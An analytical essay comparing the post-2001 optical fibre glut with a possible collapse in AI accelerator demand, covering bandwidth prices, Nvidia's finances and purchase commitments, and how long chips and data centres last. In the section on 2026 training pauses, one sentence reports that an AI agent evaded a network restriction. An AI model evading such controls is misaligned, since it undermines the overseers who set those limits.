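Creditors took most of the loss. Investors in telecom bonds recovered only a little over 20% of their money, which gives a rough idea of how far the value of the companies' assets had fallen. A carrier that leaves bankruptcy with less debt can charge less. For example, a hypothetical carrier that borrowed $1 billion at 10% to build a network costing $50 million a year to run would need $150 million a year to cover interest and operating costs. If bankruptcy cut the debt to $200 million, the carrier would need only $70 million a year and could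 cut its prices by more than half without losing money. A rival that avoided bankruptcy would have to match those prices while still paying its old debts.

The failure of a carrier often did nothing to reduce supply, an effect that Richard Elliot, chairman of the telecom service provider Band-X, described to Wired in 2004. Global Crossing, Flag Telecom and 360networks had all gone through bankruptcy and returned to selling capacity.

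Companies with cash bought from weaker ones. Level 3 received $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett in 2002, which let it start buying rivals, according to Dreazen. In December 2005 it acquired WilTel, the renamed Williams Communications, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006). American universities, through their company FiberCo, also acquired more than 2,500 route-miles of dark fibre from Level 3 in early 2003 and passed sections on to regional research networks, according to Corbato and Cotter (2005).

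A failed network could regain value. Metromedia Fiber Network went bankrupt in 2002 and emerged the next year as AboveNet. Zayo, another fibre company, bought it for $2.2 billion in 2012. By then AboveNet was a profitable business with customers in 17 US markets, so Zayo was paying for much more than old fibre.

Bandwidth prices fell quickly. In 2000 a carrier charged $1.8 million a year to lease a 155 Mb/s circuit between New York and Los Angeles. In early 2002 the same lease cost less than $150,000, according to TeleGeography figures reported in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002). That is a fall of at least 71% a year. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that the price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million by June 2001.

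TeleGeography thought in April 2002 that the glut was unlikely to push prices down further, because they were already at or below cost. But in the year to mid-2004, average prices fell another 49% on routes between European cities and 55% on routes between US cities. Stephan Beckert, TeleGeography's director of research, said that carriers "keep finding ways of redefining cost". A carrier that would otherwise leave a wavelength empty will accept any price that covers the extra cost of serving a customer.

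Competition affected prices as much as the amount of fibre did. Capacity between Paris and Frankfurt, a route served by many networks, cost about a tenth as much as capacity between Frankfurt and Belgrade, which fewer networks served. By February 2006, buyers of dark fibre were hearing that its price was rising again, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump*.

### How long does a glut last?

Suppose carriers have lit 5% of their strands. Traffic must grow 20-fold before they need the rest, if each strand keeps the same capacity. If traffic grows at a yearly rate g, and the capacity of each strand grows at a rate c, then

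years to fill = ln(1 ÷ share lit) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + c))

With traffic growth of 60% a year and no improvement in equipment, the glut lasts 6.4 years. If the capacity of each strand also grows by 26% a year, as commercial systems did after 2000, the number of strands needed grows by only 27% a year and the glut lasts 12.5 years. Small changes in the growth rate matter a great deal:

| Traffic growth a year | Years to fill, fixed capacity per strand | Years to fill, capacity per strand growing 26% a year |
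|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 6.5 |

Annual growth of 60% is a reasonable but slightly high estimate. International capacity needs grew more than 22-fold in seven years, or about 56% a year, according to Cablefax's *TeleGeography*. At 56%, the glut would last 14 years. Vint Cerf, the internet pioneer and WorldCom executive, thought traffic growth could drop to 40% in 2003. If it had stayed there, the fibre might have been unlit for most of its working life.

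Better components therefore prolonged the glut that was depressing the market for components. A carrier that replaces a 10 Gb/s transmitter with a 100 Gb/s one doesn't need to buy nine more 10 Gb/s transmitters, or amplifiers for another strand of fibre. Component makers could not avoid this by withholding better parts, because a competitor would have sold them instead.

Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) contributed more to the glut than the laying of new fibre did. Odlyzko estimated in *What caused the telecom crash* that long-distance fibre mileage grew fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. But WDM also raised the capacity of each strand about 100-fold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. This is an upper limit, because carriers would have had to buy the newest equipment for every strand to reach it.

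The calculation treats all fibre as one pool, although unused fibre in Oregon can't relieve a full route in Texas. It also assumes that nobody lays more cable and that demand grows steadily, and it ignores the extra demand that low prices create. The 26% rate describes the best systems on sale, which carriers installed later, if at all. Carriers also start laying new cable long before they have lit every strand. If they start when half the strands are lit, the glut lasts 4.9 years if equipment stays the same and 9.6 years if it improves.

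Published estimates offer a rough check on the calculation. Deseret News reported that 5% of fibre was in use in June 2001, and Young's figures imply about 15% in May 2005. The calculation gives 13% after four years if equipment improves and 33% if it doesn't. The close match between 13% and 15% is partly luck, since the two published estimates may not have measured the same thing.

Component makers should have recovered sooner than fibre makers, because carriers were using much more of their installed equipment than of their fibre. Starting from PointEast's 41.8%, growth of 60% a year in lit capacity would have filled the existing WDM systems in under two years. But carriers had also lit capacity that nobody was using, which they could sell before buying another transmitter. In October 2004, only about a quarter of lit transatlantic capacity was carrying traffic, according to Light Reading's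 *Internet Uses 85% of Bandwidth*.

### Unsold parts and idle factories

Buried fibre keeps its value longer than a laser in a warehouse does. Fibre that lasts 25 years is still usable after a 12.5-year glut, but new component designs arrived about every three years, so most parts would become uncompetitive before even a six-year glut ended.

JDS Uniphase wrote off about $775 million of inventory between 2001 and 2003, but some stock elsewhere in the supply chain stayed useful because 10 Gb/s remained the standard rate for most of the decade. Equipment makers and carriers kept using this stock instead of buying new parts, which was worse for component makers than if their customers had scrapped it.

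Factories were harder to preserve than fibre. Corning, the largest fibre maker, had idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers by February 2002, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). A chip plant needs people who know how to keep its yields up, and they find other jobs if production stops. The tools fit a narrow range of products, so they had few other buyers.

Plants and tools changed hands mostly as parts of working businesses, as when Bookham and Avanex took over the component divisions of larger companies. When demand recovered, carriers could still light fibre laid in 2000, but equipment makers could not simply restart the component industry of that year. How long idle AI accelerators would keep their value depends on whether they could be put back into use as easily as the fibre.

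### Did the glut make streaming and cloud computing possible?

Cheap long-distance capacity helped home broadband spread. Beckert told Wired that internet providers passed on some of their savings, so many people could get broadband over a telephone line for a few dollars more than dial-up. *P2P Fuels Global Bandwidth Binge* (Glasner, 2005) reports that international demand for bandwidth grew by 42% in 2004, driven by file sharing and video. By April 2006, carriers were lighting long-dormant fibre as home broadband spread, according to *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (Network Computing, 2006).

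But cheap capacity between cities does little for someone with a slow connection at home. *Excess Haunts Internet Sector* (Howe, 2002) reported that only about 13 million US homes had broadband in 2002. Plans to run fibre to homes had largely stopped after 2000 because the final stretch cost too much, according to Scientific American's *Copper for Fiber*.

Crews had opened the road outside Pam Thurston's hair salon in Seattle 28 times since 1990 to install data lines, but the salon still had no fibre connection. Running fibre a few hundred feet from a street to a building could cost $200,000. The glut could make this problem worse, because prices for high-speed connections had fallen by nearly two-thirds in three years, so a telecom company needed longer to earn back the cost of connecting a building. One provider, Electric Lightwave, would now connect a building only if the customer's use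 would pay for the connection within three years, according to The Seattle Times.

Local networks had less spare capacity than long-distance ones. In the six most competitive US city markets, local bandwidth was only half the long-distance bandwidth passing through, according to Light Reading's *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport*. In 2004 Band-X estimated that carrying data over the last mile could cost twice as much as over the long-distance part of the route. At that ratio, free long-distance transport would have cut the total cost by only a third.

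Streaming therefore depended more on the companies that upgraded telephone lines and cable networks and later built fibre to homes. The long-distance network could also have supported early streaming with far fewer strands. Odlyzko estimated that US internet traffic averaged about 300 Gb/s in late 2002, less than half of what one fibre could carry with 80 wavelengths at 10 Gb/s each. Networks need many separate routes and spare capacity for peaks and failures, but not hundreds of strands on each route. WDM would have made capacity cheap even if carriers had laid much less cable, though competition and bankruptcies probably made it cheap sooner.

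The case is somewhat stronger for cloud computing. A company with large data centres can buy or lease dark strands between them and install its own equipment, without waiting for anyone to rewire homes. Google said in 2006 that dark fibre was part of its long-term plans. By 2023, content and cloud companies used more than 70% of the world's bandwidth, according to TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2025* (2025). But by then, more than two decades after the boom, companies had laid a great deal of newer fibre. In the United States, they installed an estimated 19 million miles in 2011, the most since 2000.

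## Would progress in AI chips stall after a similar collapse in demand?

Optical component makers lost most of their sales after 2001 even though internet traffic kept growing. Designers of accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, could also lose most of their orders while people kept using AI. Whether chip progress then stalled would depend on why orders fell. Nvidia, by far the largest accelerator designer, could probably keep its engineers at work through a financial crash like the one in 2001. But it has promised to buy so many parts from suppliers that it is less able to absorb a fall in sales than its profits suggest.

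### Three kinds of collapse

In a financial crash, share prices would fall and lenders would become cautious. Companies that buy accelerators with outside money would then cancel orders, even if their own customers wanted more AI than before.

A halt to frontier training, the training of the most capable new models, would leave the money in place but remove one reason to spend it. People would carry on using existing models. Running a model for its users, called inference, also takes accelerators, and most machines that train models can do it. As an invented example, suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, uses 40,000 of them for training, and sees the use of its models grow by 50% a year. If it stops training and moves those 40,000 to inference, then

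years until it needs more = ln(100,000 ÷ 60,000) ÷ ln(1.5) = 1.3

The company could go more than a year without buying accelerators for growth, even with its business growing by 50% a year. If use doubled every year, it could still wait about nine months. Real numbers for this formula are hard to find because Nvidia does not report training and inference sales separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

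A fall in all AI demand would be worse. If AI disappointed customers and they stopped paying for it, companies would have idle accelerators and no growth in demand to put them to use.

The 2001 bust was mostly a financial crash. Carriers had borrowed in expectation of much faster growth than they got, and then the lending stopped. The bust also resembled a training halt in that carriers could meet rising demand for years from capacity they already owned. But traffic never fell, so the bust provides very little evidence about what would happen if people used AI less.

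### Who buys accelerators, and with whose money?

Many of the carriers that bought optical equipment in 2000 were young companies with large debts and no other business. The largest buyers of AI accelerators, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, are much stronger financially. They planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results. They also earn money from advertising, software and shopping, so they could keep buying through a crash that shut other companies out of the market.

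Nvidia has so few large buyers that a cut in orders by one or two of them would hurt its sales as much as the failure of many small carriers hurt Nortel's.

Financially weaker buyers are also becoming more important. In the quarter to October 2026, the biggest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, 71% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). All other customers bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. On those growth rates, their share of Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from about 31% to 44% in a year. This group includes industrial companies and large businesses with plenty of money, but also AI cloud companies, which buy accelerators to rent out and often borrow to do so.

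Nvidia also supports some of its customers financially, much as Lucent and Nortel did. According to Tom's Hardware, it could owe as much as $118 billion under guarantees, including $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. That is the most Nvidia could lose, and it expects to lose less. But the guarantees are most likely to cost it money when AI companies are in trouble, which is also when it would be losing orders.

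Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth about $35 billion in January, according to its balance sheet, and $109.7 billion in October, according to ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Some of this rise came from higher valuations, which a crash would reverse.

Other investors may soon provide much more financing. Nvidia (2026) announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and three other financial companies to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, although the parties had yet to sign definitive agreements. If they raise the money, outside lenders will bear more of the risk than they did when equipment makers financed carriers directly. Accelerator sales would also depend more on credit, which would make them more exposed to a crash like that of 2001.

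Nvidia's customers also owe it more. In the quarter to July 2026, their unpaid bills rose by $22.3 billion, to $63.1 billion, while Nvidia's sales rose by $14.6 billion. The unpaid bills equaled about 60 days of sales, up from 45 a quarter earlier. Nvidia may simply have delivered more at the end of the quarter, but when vendors lend to their customers, unpaid bills usually rise relative to sales before the customers fail.

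### How far could Nvidia's sales fall?

JDS Uniphase's research spending peaked at 23.2% of sales in its 2002 financial year. Nvidia starts from a much lower share. In the quarter to July 2026, it spent $7.05 billion on research and had sales of $96.2 billion, so research took 7.3% of sales. If it kept research spending constant, the fall in sales that would bring it to JDS Uniphase's worst share is

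fall = 1 − research ÷ (0.232 × sales) = 1 − 7.05 ÷ (0.232 × 96.2) = 68%

A 68% fall would cut Nvidia's quarterly sales to about $30.4 billion. Its sales were $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 (Nvidia, 2025), so the fall would take it back only about two years.

Nvidia's sales have risen since July, so it could withstand a slightly larger fall. In the quarter to October, it had sales of $115.8 billion and total operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which cover research, sales and administration. Even if it had spent all $9.2 billion on research, sales could have fallen by 66%. If research made up the same share of operating expenses as in July, sales could have fallen by about 71%.

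JDS Uniphase could absorb a smaller fall in sales than Nvidia could. If it had kept research spending constant, a 56% fall in sales would have raised that spending to 23.2% of sales. If Nvidia cut research spending by 22%, as JDS Uniphase did in 2002, its sales could fall 75% from their July level before research spending reached the same share.

The research share matters less than whether a company can pay for the research, which depends mainly on its gross margin. JDS Uniphase's gross margin was negative in 2002, while Nvidia's was 75% in the quarter to July 2026. The table shows the gross margin Nvidia would need to cover its $8.4 billion of operating expenses at lower sales. The last two rows use the falls in JDS Uniphase's total sales and communications sales between 2001 and 2003.

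| Fall in Nvidia's sales | Quarterly sales ($ billion) | Research as share of sales | Gross margin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 7.3% | 9% |
| 50% | 48.1 | 14.7% | 17% |
| 68% | 30.4 | 23.2% | 28% |
| 79% | 20.2 | 34.9% | 42% |
| 88% | 11.5 | 61.1% | 73% |

If Nvidia could keep its 75% margin, it would still break even after losing 88% of its sales. JDS Uniphase had a smaller cushion, with a margin of only 28.6% even in 2001.

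Nvidia also has cash it could redirect to research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, about four times its research spending in the July quarter. To protect research, the board could stop buying back shares before dismissing any engineers. But Nvidia's debt rose from $8.5 billion in January to $33.4 billion in July, and it borrowed most of the new money in a quarter when it paid shareholders about $26 billion.

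### The parts Nvidia has promised to buy

The table assumes that Nvidia's production costs fall along with its sales, but they might not. Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips, and by the end of October it had committed to $390 billion of future purchases of parts and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. These commitments had more than tripled from $119 billion at the end of April, while quarterly sales rose by 42%.

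Nvidia expects to pay $203 billion of this in its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027. That is about what its production would cost that year if its own forecast is right. It forecasts that sales will grow by about 75%, from roughly $424 billion to $741 billion. It expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% on those sales, so production should cost between $200 billion and $208 billion. The match may be partly coincidence, since some of the parts will go into later products.

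Suppose demand falls in 2027 and suppliers hold Nvidia to every contract. It has to pay the full $203 billion, can't sell the surplus, and spends $44 billion on research and its other operating expenses, four times its forecast for the quarter to January. Then

break-even sales = $203 billion + $44 billion = $247 billion

That figure is only 42% below what Nvidia expects to sell this financial year. It is more than the company sold in the whole year to January 2026, which was about $213 billion if the last quarter matched its forecast. If sales fell to $122 billion a year, research spending would equal the highest share of sales it reached at JDS Uniphase, and Nvidia would have an operating loss of about $125 billion. Nvidia held $57 billion in cash and debt securities in July.

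This is a deliberately harsh case. Suppliers often let a large customer postpone orders because they will want its business later, and Nvidia would have some profitable quarters before the losses began. Nvidia might also pay suppliers to cancel some contracts, as some of JDS Uniphase's customers did. But the calculation assumes that Nvidia keeps its prices up, and it would probably cut them if it had many unsold accelerators.

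The same contracts protect the suppliers. In 2001 equipment makers could stop ordering lasers almost at once, so the component makers took most of the loss. If Nvidia has to honour its commitments, memory makers will still be paid for a year or more after demand falls, and can continue their research. The risk of a sudden stop has moved from the suppliers to Nvidia, which has the largest profits. That seems better for technical progress, unless demand falls far enough to ruin Nvidia.

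### Does anyone else pay for the technology?

Coherent optics arrived during the bust partly because buyers of computers and phones were paying for better silicon. AI accelerators once benefited from another market in the same way. Nvidia developed its early graphics chips for video games, and AI researchers later found that the chips were good at training models.

Gaming and Nvidia's other markets outside data centres can no longer fund its research. In the October quarter, data centres accounted for 93% of sales, and everything else came to $8.2 billion. In the July quarter, sales outside data centres were $7.2 billion, barely more than the research budget of $7.05 billion. If data-centre demand collapsed, a chip designer with a more balanced business could rely on its other products, but Nvidia would have to cut its research enormously.

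AI has also become a leading source of demand for advanced silicon. Phone and computer makers would still want faster processors after an AI collapse, so chip manufacturers would have reason to keep making transistors smaller. But they would have to recover the cost of each new generation from fewer customers, so they might introduce new generations less often.

Memory and packaging are more exposed. Accelerators combine stacks of fast memory and a processor in one package, and few other products need so much of either fast memory or this kind of packaging. Nvidia attributed the latest rise in its commitments mainly to multiyear agreements for memory. Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company might prepay suppliers or help them financially in other ways so they could expand faster. After a collapse, those suppliers would have new factories and no comparable customer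 for them. In 2001 the equivalent products were amplifiers and narrowly tuned lasers, which hardly anyone outside telecoms wanted.

So progress in silicon helped optics during its bust, and AI chips might not get similar help during theirs. But engineers can improve an accelerator without smaller transistors by changing how it stores numbers, moving data around it more efficiently, or designing it for inference alone. Nvidia already sells an accelerator made specifically for inference, the Groq 3 LPX. This kind of work mostly takes engineers' time, and Nvidia can afford to pay many engineers.

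### Would anyone buy the better chips?

Carriers with spare capacity were unwilling to upgrade after 2001, and owners of idle accelerators could be just as unwilling to buy better ones. Even a chip designer with plenty of money may cancel a product that nobody will order.

Unlike fibre, accelerators use a great deal of electricity whenever they run, so a new chip can be worth buying just because it does the same work with less. Nvidia said in 2025 that its Blackwell chips delivered ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation in one set of inference tests. Nvidia chose which result to publicise, and ten is probably not typical. But even a gain of two or three times would interest a company whose data centre had no power to spare.

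In a slump, power would be less scarce. An owner with half its machines switched off would compare the price of a new accelerator with the electricity it would save, and at current prices would often do better to keep the old one. But Nvidia could afford to cut its prices a long way because so much of the price is margin, an option component makers did not have in 2002.

If Nvidia's chips became cheap, Google, Amazon and other large buyers that design some of their own accelerators might close their chip teams, much as equipment makers sold their component divisions once outside suppliers had parts to spare. But they might keep the teams to avoid depending on Nvidia again, and they have the money to do so. An analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market against its customers' in-house chips, and according to Tom's Hardware she largely avoided the question.

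After a financial crash, new accelerator designs would probably continue, but with longer gaps between generations and slower progress in memory and packaging. Start-ups would suffer most once they had spent the money they raised in the boom, as they did after 2001. If training halted, research would shift towards making inference cheaper. That might be productive, since some of the most useful optical engineering after 2001 saved customers money. Only a deep and lasting fall in all AI demand seems likely to stall progress for years. In that case, even Nvidia's sales would be far too low to support its research budget, and the company would have to make cuts, as JDS Uniphase did.

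### Did the 2026 pauses change chip orders?

Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026 were a small test of a training halt. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models, and some uses of them, after an agent evaded a network restriction, according to the Press Trust of India.

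All of this happened during Nvidia's quarter from 27 July to 25 October, but the quarter's results show no sign of it. Data-centre sales rose by 21% from the previous quarter. On 26 August, eight days after OpenAI's first announcement, Nvidia forecast total sales of no more than about $110 billion for the quarter, but it sold $115.8 billion. Purchase commitments rose by $111 billion over the quarter. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70% to 75%, and Kress said that demand still exceeded supply.

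That is reasonable evidence that a pause of a few weeks at two companies does not reduce chip orders, but we can infer little from it about a long halt. Buyers order accelerators months ahead, so most of the October quarter's sales must have come from decisions made before August. A company that pauses one training run can use the machines for another, or to serve its customers. And when other buyers are waiting for every chip, Nvidia's total sales stay the same even if one customer drops out.

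The contracts would also slow any response to a pause in training. If OpenAI stopped training for a year, it would still owe rent on the data centres it had leased, and their owners would still have loans to repay. The effect would appear later, when OpenAI decided whether to lease another campus. Better evidence of an effect would be a large buyer that postponed a delivery or lowered its spending plans and cited the training pauses as the reason.

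### Optical component makers now depend on AI

Lumentum, the JDS Uniphase spin-off, shows how closely the two industries have become linked. Its sales rose from $1.645 billion to $3.01 billion in the financial year to June 2026 (Schmal, Schneider and Zoller, *Lumentum-Aktie springt nach starkem Quartal und optimistischer Prognose deutlich an*, 2026). In the following quarter they reached $1.262 billion, 136% more than a year earlier (RTTNews, *Lumentum Q1 Earnings Surges, Shares Fall On Acquisition News*, 2026). The company expected sales to rise by another $350 million in the quarter after that, an increase larger than its total sales in a quarter two years before.

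Most of this growth comes from AI data centres. Lumentum had sales of $402 million in the last quarter of 2024, so about 68% of its sales in the latest quarter came from growth since then. If nearly all of that growth came from AI, then AI accounts for roughly two-thirds of the company's sales. This rough estimate could be too high, because telecom customers may be buying more too, or too low, because some of the 2024 sales also went to data centres.

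Lumentum is earning money in a way that JDS Uniphase's component business never did after 2001. Its gross margin rose from 24.8% in late 2024, typical of a component maker in 2008, to 36.1% a year later. Its operating margin reached 28.5% in the quarter to September 2026. It reported a $7.2 billion loss for the quarter to June, but that loss, like JDS Uniphase's $56 billion loss in 2001, is a poor guide to the business. The loss involved no cash. It arose because Lumentum issued shares to pay off some of its debt, and its share price had risen so far that those shares were worth $7.8 billion more than the accounts had allowed for.

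Lumentum is expanding in ways that would be hard to reverse. It bought an indium phosphide plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, to make more lasers for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE Stock Gains Then Fades After-Hours As $7.2B Loss Overshadows Beat*. It also signed a contract for indium phosphide wafers that runs until 2031 and includes $87 million of prepayments. Nvidia, which needs the lasers, invested $2 billion in Lumentum. Component makers in 2000 expanded based on orders from equipment makers, whereas Lumentum at least has some of its customer's money in advance.

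Telecom customers would not pay for some of these products after 2001. Lumentum sold record numbers of lasers with a built-in modulator, the kind of integrated chip that many component makers had given up developing when they moved production to Asia. By the end of 2025, its unfilled orders for optical switches were well above $400 million. Another order, worth several hundred million dollars and due for delivery in the first half of 2027, was for co-packaged optics, which place the optical parts in the same package as a network switch chip. If AI spending collapsed, these products would lose their main customers just as factories were starting to make them in large numbers.

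In November 2026 the chip company Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum for $115 billion, about 25 times Lumentum's likely sales for calendar 2026, including its forecast for the last quarter. In 2000 Corning and Nortel discussed a price for Nortel's component business as high as about 40 times that year's expected sales. Lumentum has far better profits to justify its price than Nortel's business did, but they depend on AI companies continuing to build data centres at roughly the present rate.

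## How much usable hardware would an AI collapse leave behind?

After 2001, carriers could leave fibre dark for a decade and still light it when traffic grew, but owners of idle AI data centres could not wait that long. Walsh (2026), in *The AI boom’s infrastructure problem*, argues that cable is passive and can sit unused until demand grows, while a glut of data centres would leave only "posh sheds, scrap metal and electricity bills". He is right that accelerators lose value quickly, but he probably underrates how much the buildings and used hardware would still be worth.

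### What lasts and what wears out

Accelerators account for about 39% of the cost of building an AI data centre, networking for about 13% and ordinary processors for about 3%, according to Bernstein analysts cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The other 45% pays for everything from memory and storage to the building. Goedecke puts land, power, cooling and similar items at 30% to 50% in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*.

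Operators of the Jean Zay supercomputer in France use accelerators heavily for five or six years and then for several more in lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The assessment assumes that cooling equipment lasts 20 years and power equipment 25.

A cost model by the research institute Epoch AI can give a rough estimate of how long networks and buildings last. For a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, it assigns 24% of the price of servers and networking to each year, but only 13% of the price of the building. At an interest rate of 10%, those shares imply lives of about 6 years for the servers and networking and 15 years for the building.

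| Part | Share of building cost | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 39% | 5–6 years of heavy use, then several of lighter use |
| Networking | 13% | 6 years |
| Building | 30–50% with land, power and cooling | 15 years |
| Cooling | included above | 20 years |
| Power equipment | included above | 25 years |
| Fibre to the site | small but uncertain | 25–30 years |

A grid connection can remain useful for longer than the equipment it powers. Cryptocurrency mining machines were no use for AI, but the power supply at their sites was useful. Companies that built these sites now rent out computing power, and many have an advantage over established data centres because they already have access to electricity, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?*

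Buildings and cooling systems may become outdated before they wear out. Operators in China are moving from cabinets that draw 7 to 10 kilowatts (kW) to liquid-cooled ones that draw 20 kW, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. Nvidia's newest racks hold 72 accelerators and need about 150 kW, based on figures from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A hall designed for the older cabinets would need new pipes and cables before it could run one of these Nvidia racks.

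### How long does an accelerator last?

Published estimates of a chip's life range from one year to nine, partly because people use "life" to mean different things. It can mean the period over which accountants spread the purchase price, the time until the chip fails, or the time until its owner replaces it with a better one.

According to SiliconANGLE, the accounting period is often six years at the largest cloud companies and four or five at neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Nvidia defends a range of four to six years, while the investor Michael Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton think two or three is realistic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The choice greatly affects reported profits. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A chip can keep working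 after its value in the accounts reaches zero.

The claim that chips physically fail within three years has weak support. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* attributes it to an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the quotation to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who seems to have taken it from a paid interview. Goedecke points out that such interviews reward people for sounding certain.

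Better data come from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 chip-years of use and finds that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. According to Goedecke's reading of the study, more than 95% of the chips in the best-cooled part of each cabinet survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on the chip's position. Titan's chips used less power than today's accelerators, so these figures may be too optimistic for AI hardware.

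AFP cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9% for chips. At that rate, 83% would still work after two years and 62% after five, even if nobody could repair the ones that failed.

The real loss is probably smaller. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 accelerators. Hardware caused 78% of them. At eight accelerators per server, that is about 8 hardware interruptions a year per 100 accelerators, close to Meta's rate. But an interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has failed permanently, and faults in the accelerators' computing circuits caused only 7.4% of the total.

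Cloud companies have kept many older accelerators for more than six years. Microsoft's Azure retired several Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch, according to Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation*. Ornn sells data on accelerator prices, but anyone can check the retirement dates.

Accelerators become obsolete for the largest training runs sooner. Epoch AI studied Nvidia's V100, first sold in the late 2010s, and newer chip designs. For each design, it identified the last model trained on the chip that ranked among the ten largest when the model was released. That model came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Only five designs were old enough to count. These figures start from the chip's release, so a company that bought a chip two years later had about two years left to use it for the largest training runs.

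Owners can then move the chip to easier work. The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), estimates that an accelerator can be used for training for 18 to 24 months and then for inference for around five years. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters, so short-lived chips need not ruin its owner. A company whose data centre opened just before a collapse would not have had time to earn back that cost.

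### If everyone stopped buying

Suppose a company keeps every accelerator for exactly L years and has bought the same number each year. If it then stops buying, the share of its fleet still in use after t years is

share left = 1 − t ÷ L

If AI hardware lasts five years and its ages are evenly spread at the time of the collapse, 60% would still be usable after two years and none after five. If fibre lasts 25 years and its ages are also evenly spread, 80% would still be usable after five years.

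| Life of each part | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 0% |
| 5 years | 60% | 0% |
| 7 years | 71% | 29% |
| 10 years | 80% | 50% |
| 25 years | 92% | 80% |

Real fleets are much younger than this because companies bought most of their accelerators recently. If purchases had been growing at a yearly rate g before they stopped, then

share left = (1 − (1 + g)^−(L − t)) ÷ (1 − (1 + g)^−L)

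Nvidia's quarterly sales grew by about 80% a year between October 2024 and October 2026. If the fleet had grown at that rate and hardware lasted five years, 87% of it would be left after two years and 47% after four. None would be left after five, so having a young fleet would help only in a short slump.

Owners would also keep chips longer if they couldn't afford new ones. A company that raised its retirement age from five years to seven when the collapse began would retire no chips in the first two years. After five years, it would still have 40% of its original chips if the fleet had been evenly aged, or 73% if the fleet had been growing by 80% a year. Some chips would fail sooner, but the owner could repair servers with parts from dead ones. It could also switch off machines it didn't need to reduce wear, but they would still become obsolete.

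### When is an old chip worth running?

Once a company has bought a chip, it should run it whenever the output earns more than the power and upkeep cost, regardless of the purchase price. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) applies the same test to Nvidia's H100, the main accelerator of 2023 and 2024. If the H100's electricity and cooling cost more than its work can earn, the chip is worth almost nothing, whatever its book value.

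Electricity is cheap compared with the chip. An accelerator that draws 1 kW all year at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour costs

1 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = about $700

That is 8 cents an hour. Companies were renting H100s for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If cooling, repairs and staff tripled the bill, an owner who could rent out the chip all year would still break even at 24 cents an hour.

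Bandwidth prices between New York and Los Angeles fell by about 92% from 2000 to early 2002. The same fall would cut the price of renting an H100 to about 22 cents an hour, just below the break-even price. So H100s would still be worth running unless rental prices fell about as far as bandwidth prices did, even though the chips are now two generations behind Nvidia's best.

Buying a new accelerator is a different decision because its price far exceeds the cost of powering it for a year. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60% of the model site's yearly cost. That implies a purchase price of about $21 billion, or roughly $44,000 for each accelerator and its share of the server, if the site holds 480,000 accelerators. Each would use about 2 kW, so a year's power would cost around 3% of the price.

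Goedecke repeats a claim that Nvidia's B100 uses twice as much power as the older A100 and does five times as much work. If the old chip draws 1 kW, five of them cost $3,500 a year to power. One new chip could do the same work for $1,400, a saving of $2,100. At a price of $44,000, the new chip would take 21 years to pay for itself in electricity savings.

Only a site short of power has a better reason to upgrade. With 1,000 kW, it could run 1,000 old chips or 500 new ones, and the new ones together would do two and a half times as much work.

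On the same figures, owners would shut down old chips first. Doing one old chip's work for a year takes $280 of electricity on the new chip and $700 on the old one. If there were enough idle new chips to meet all demand, competition between their owners could push the price of computing below the cost of running an old chip. Old chips would then be worth running only where electricity was very cheap, or for owners who couldn't easily rent newer ones.

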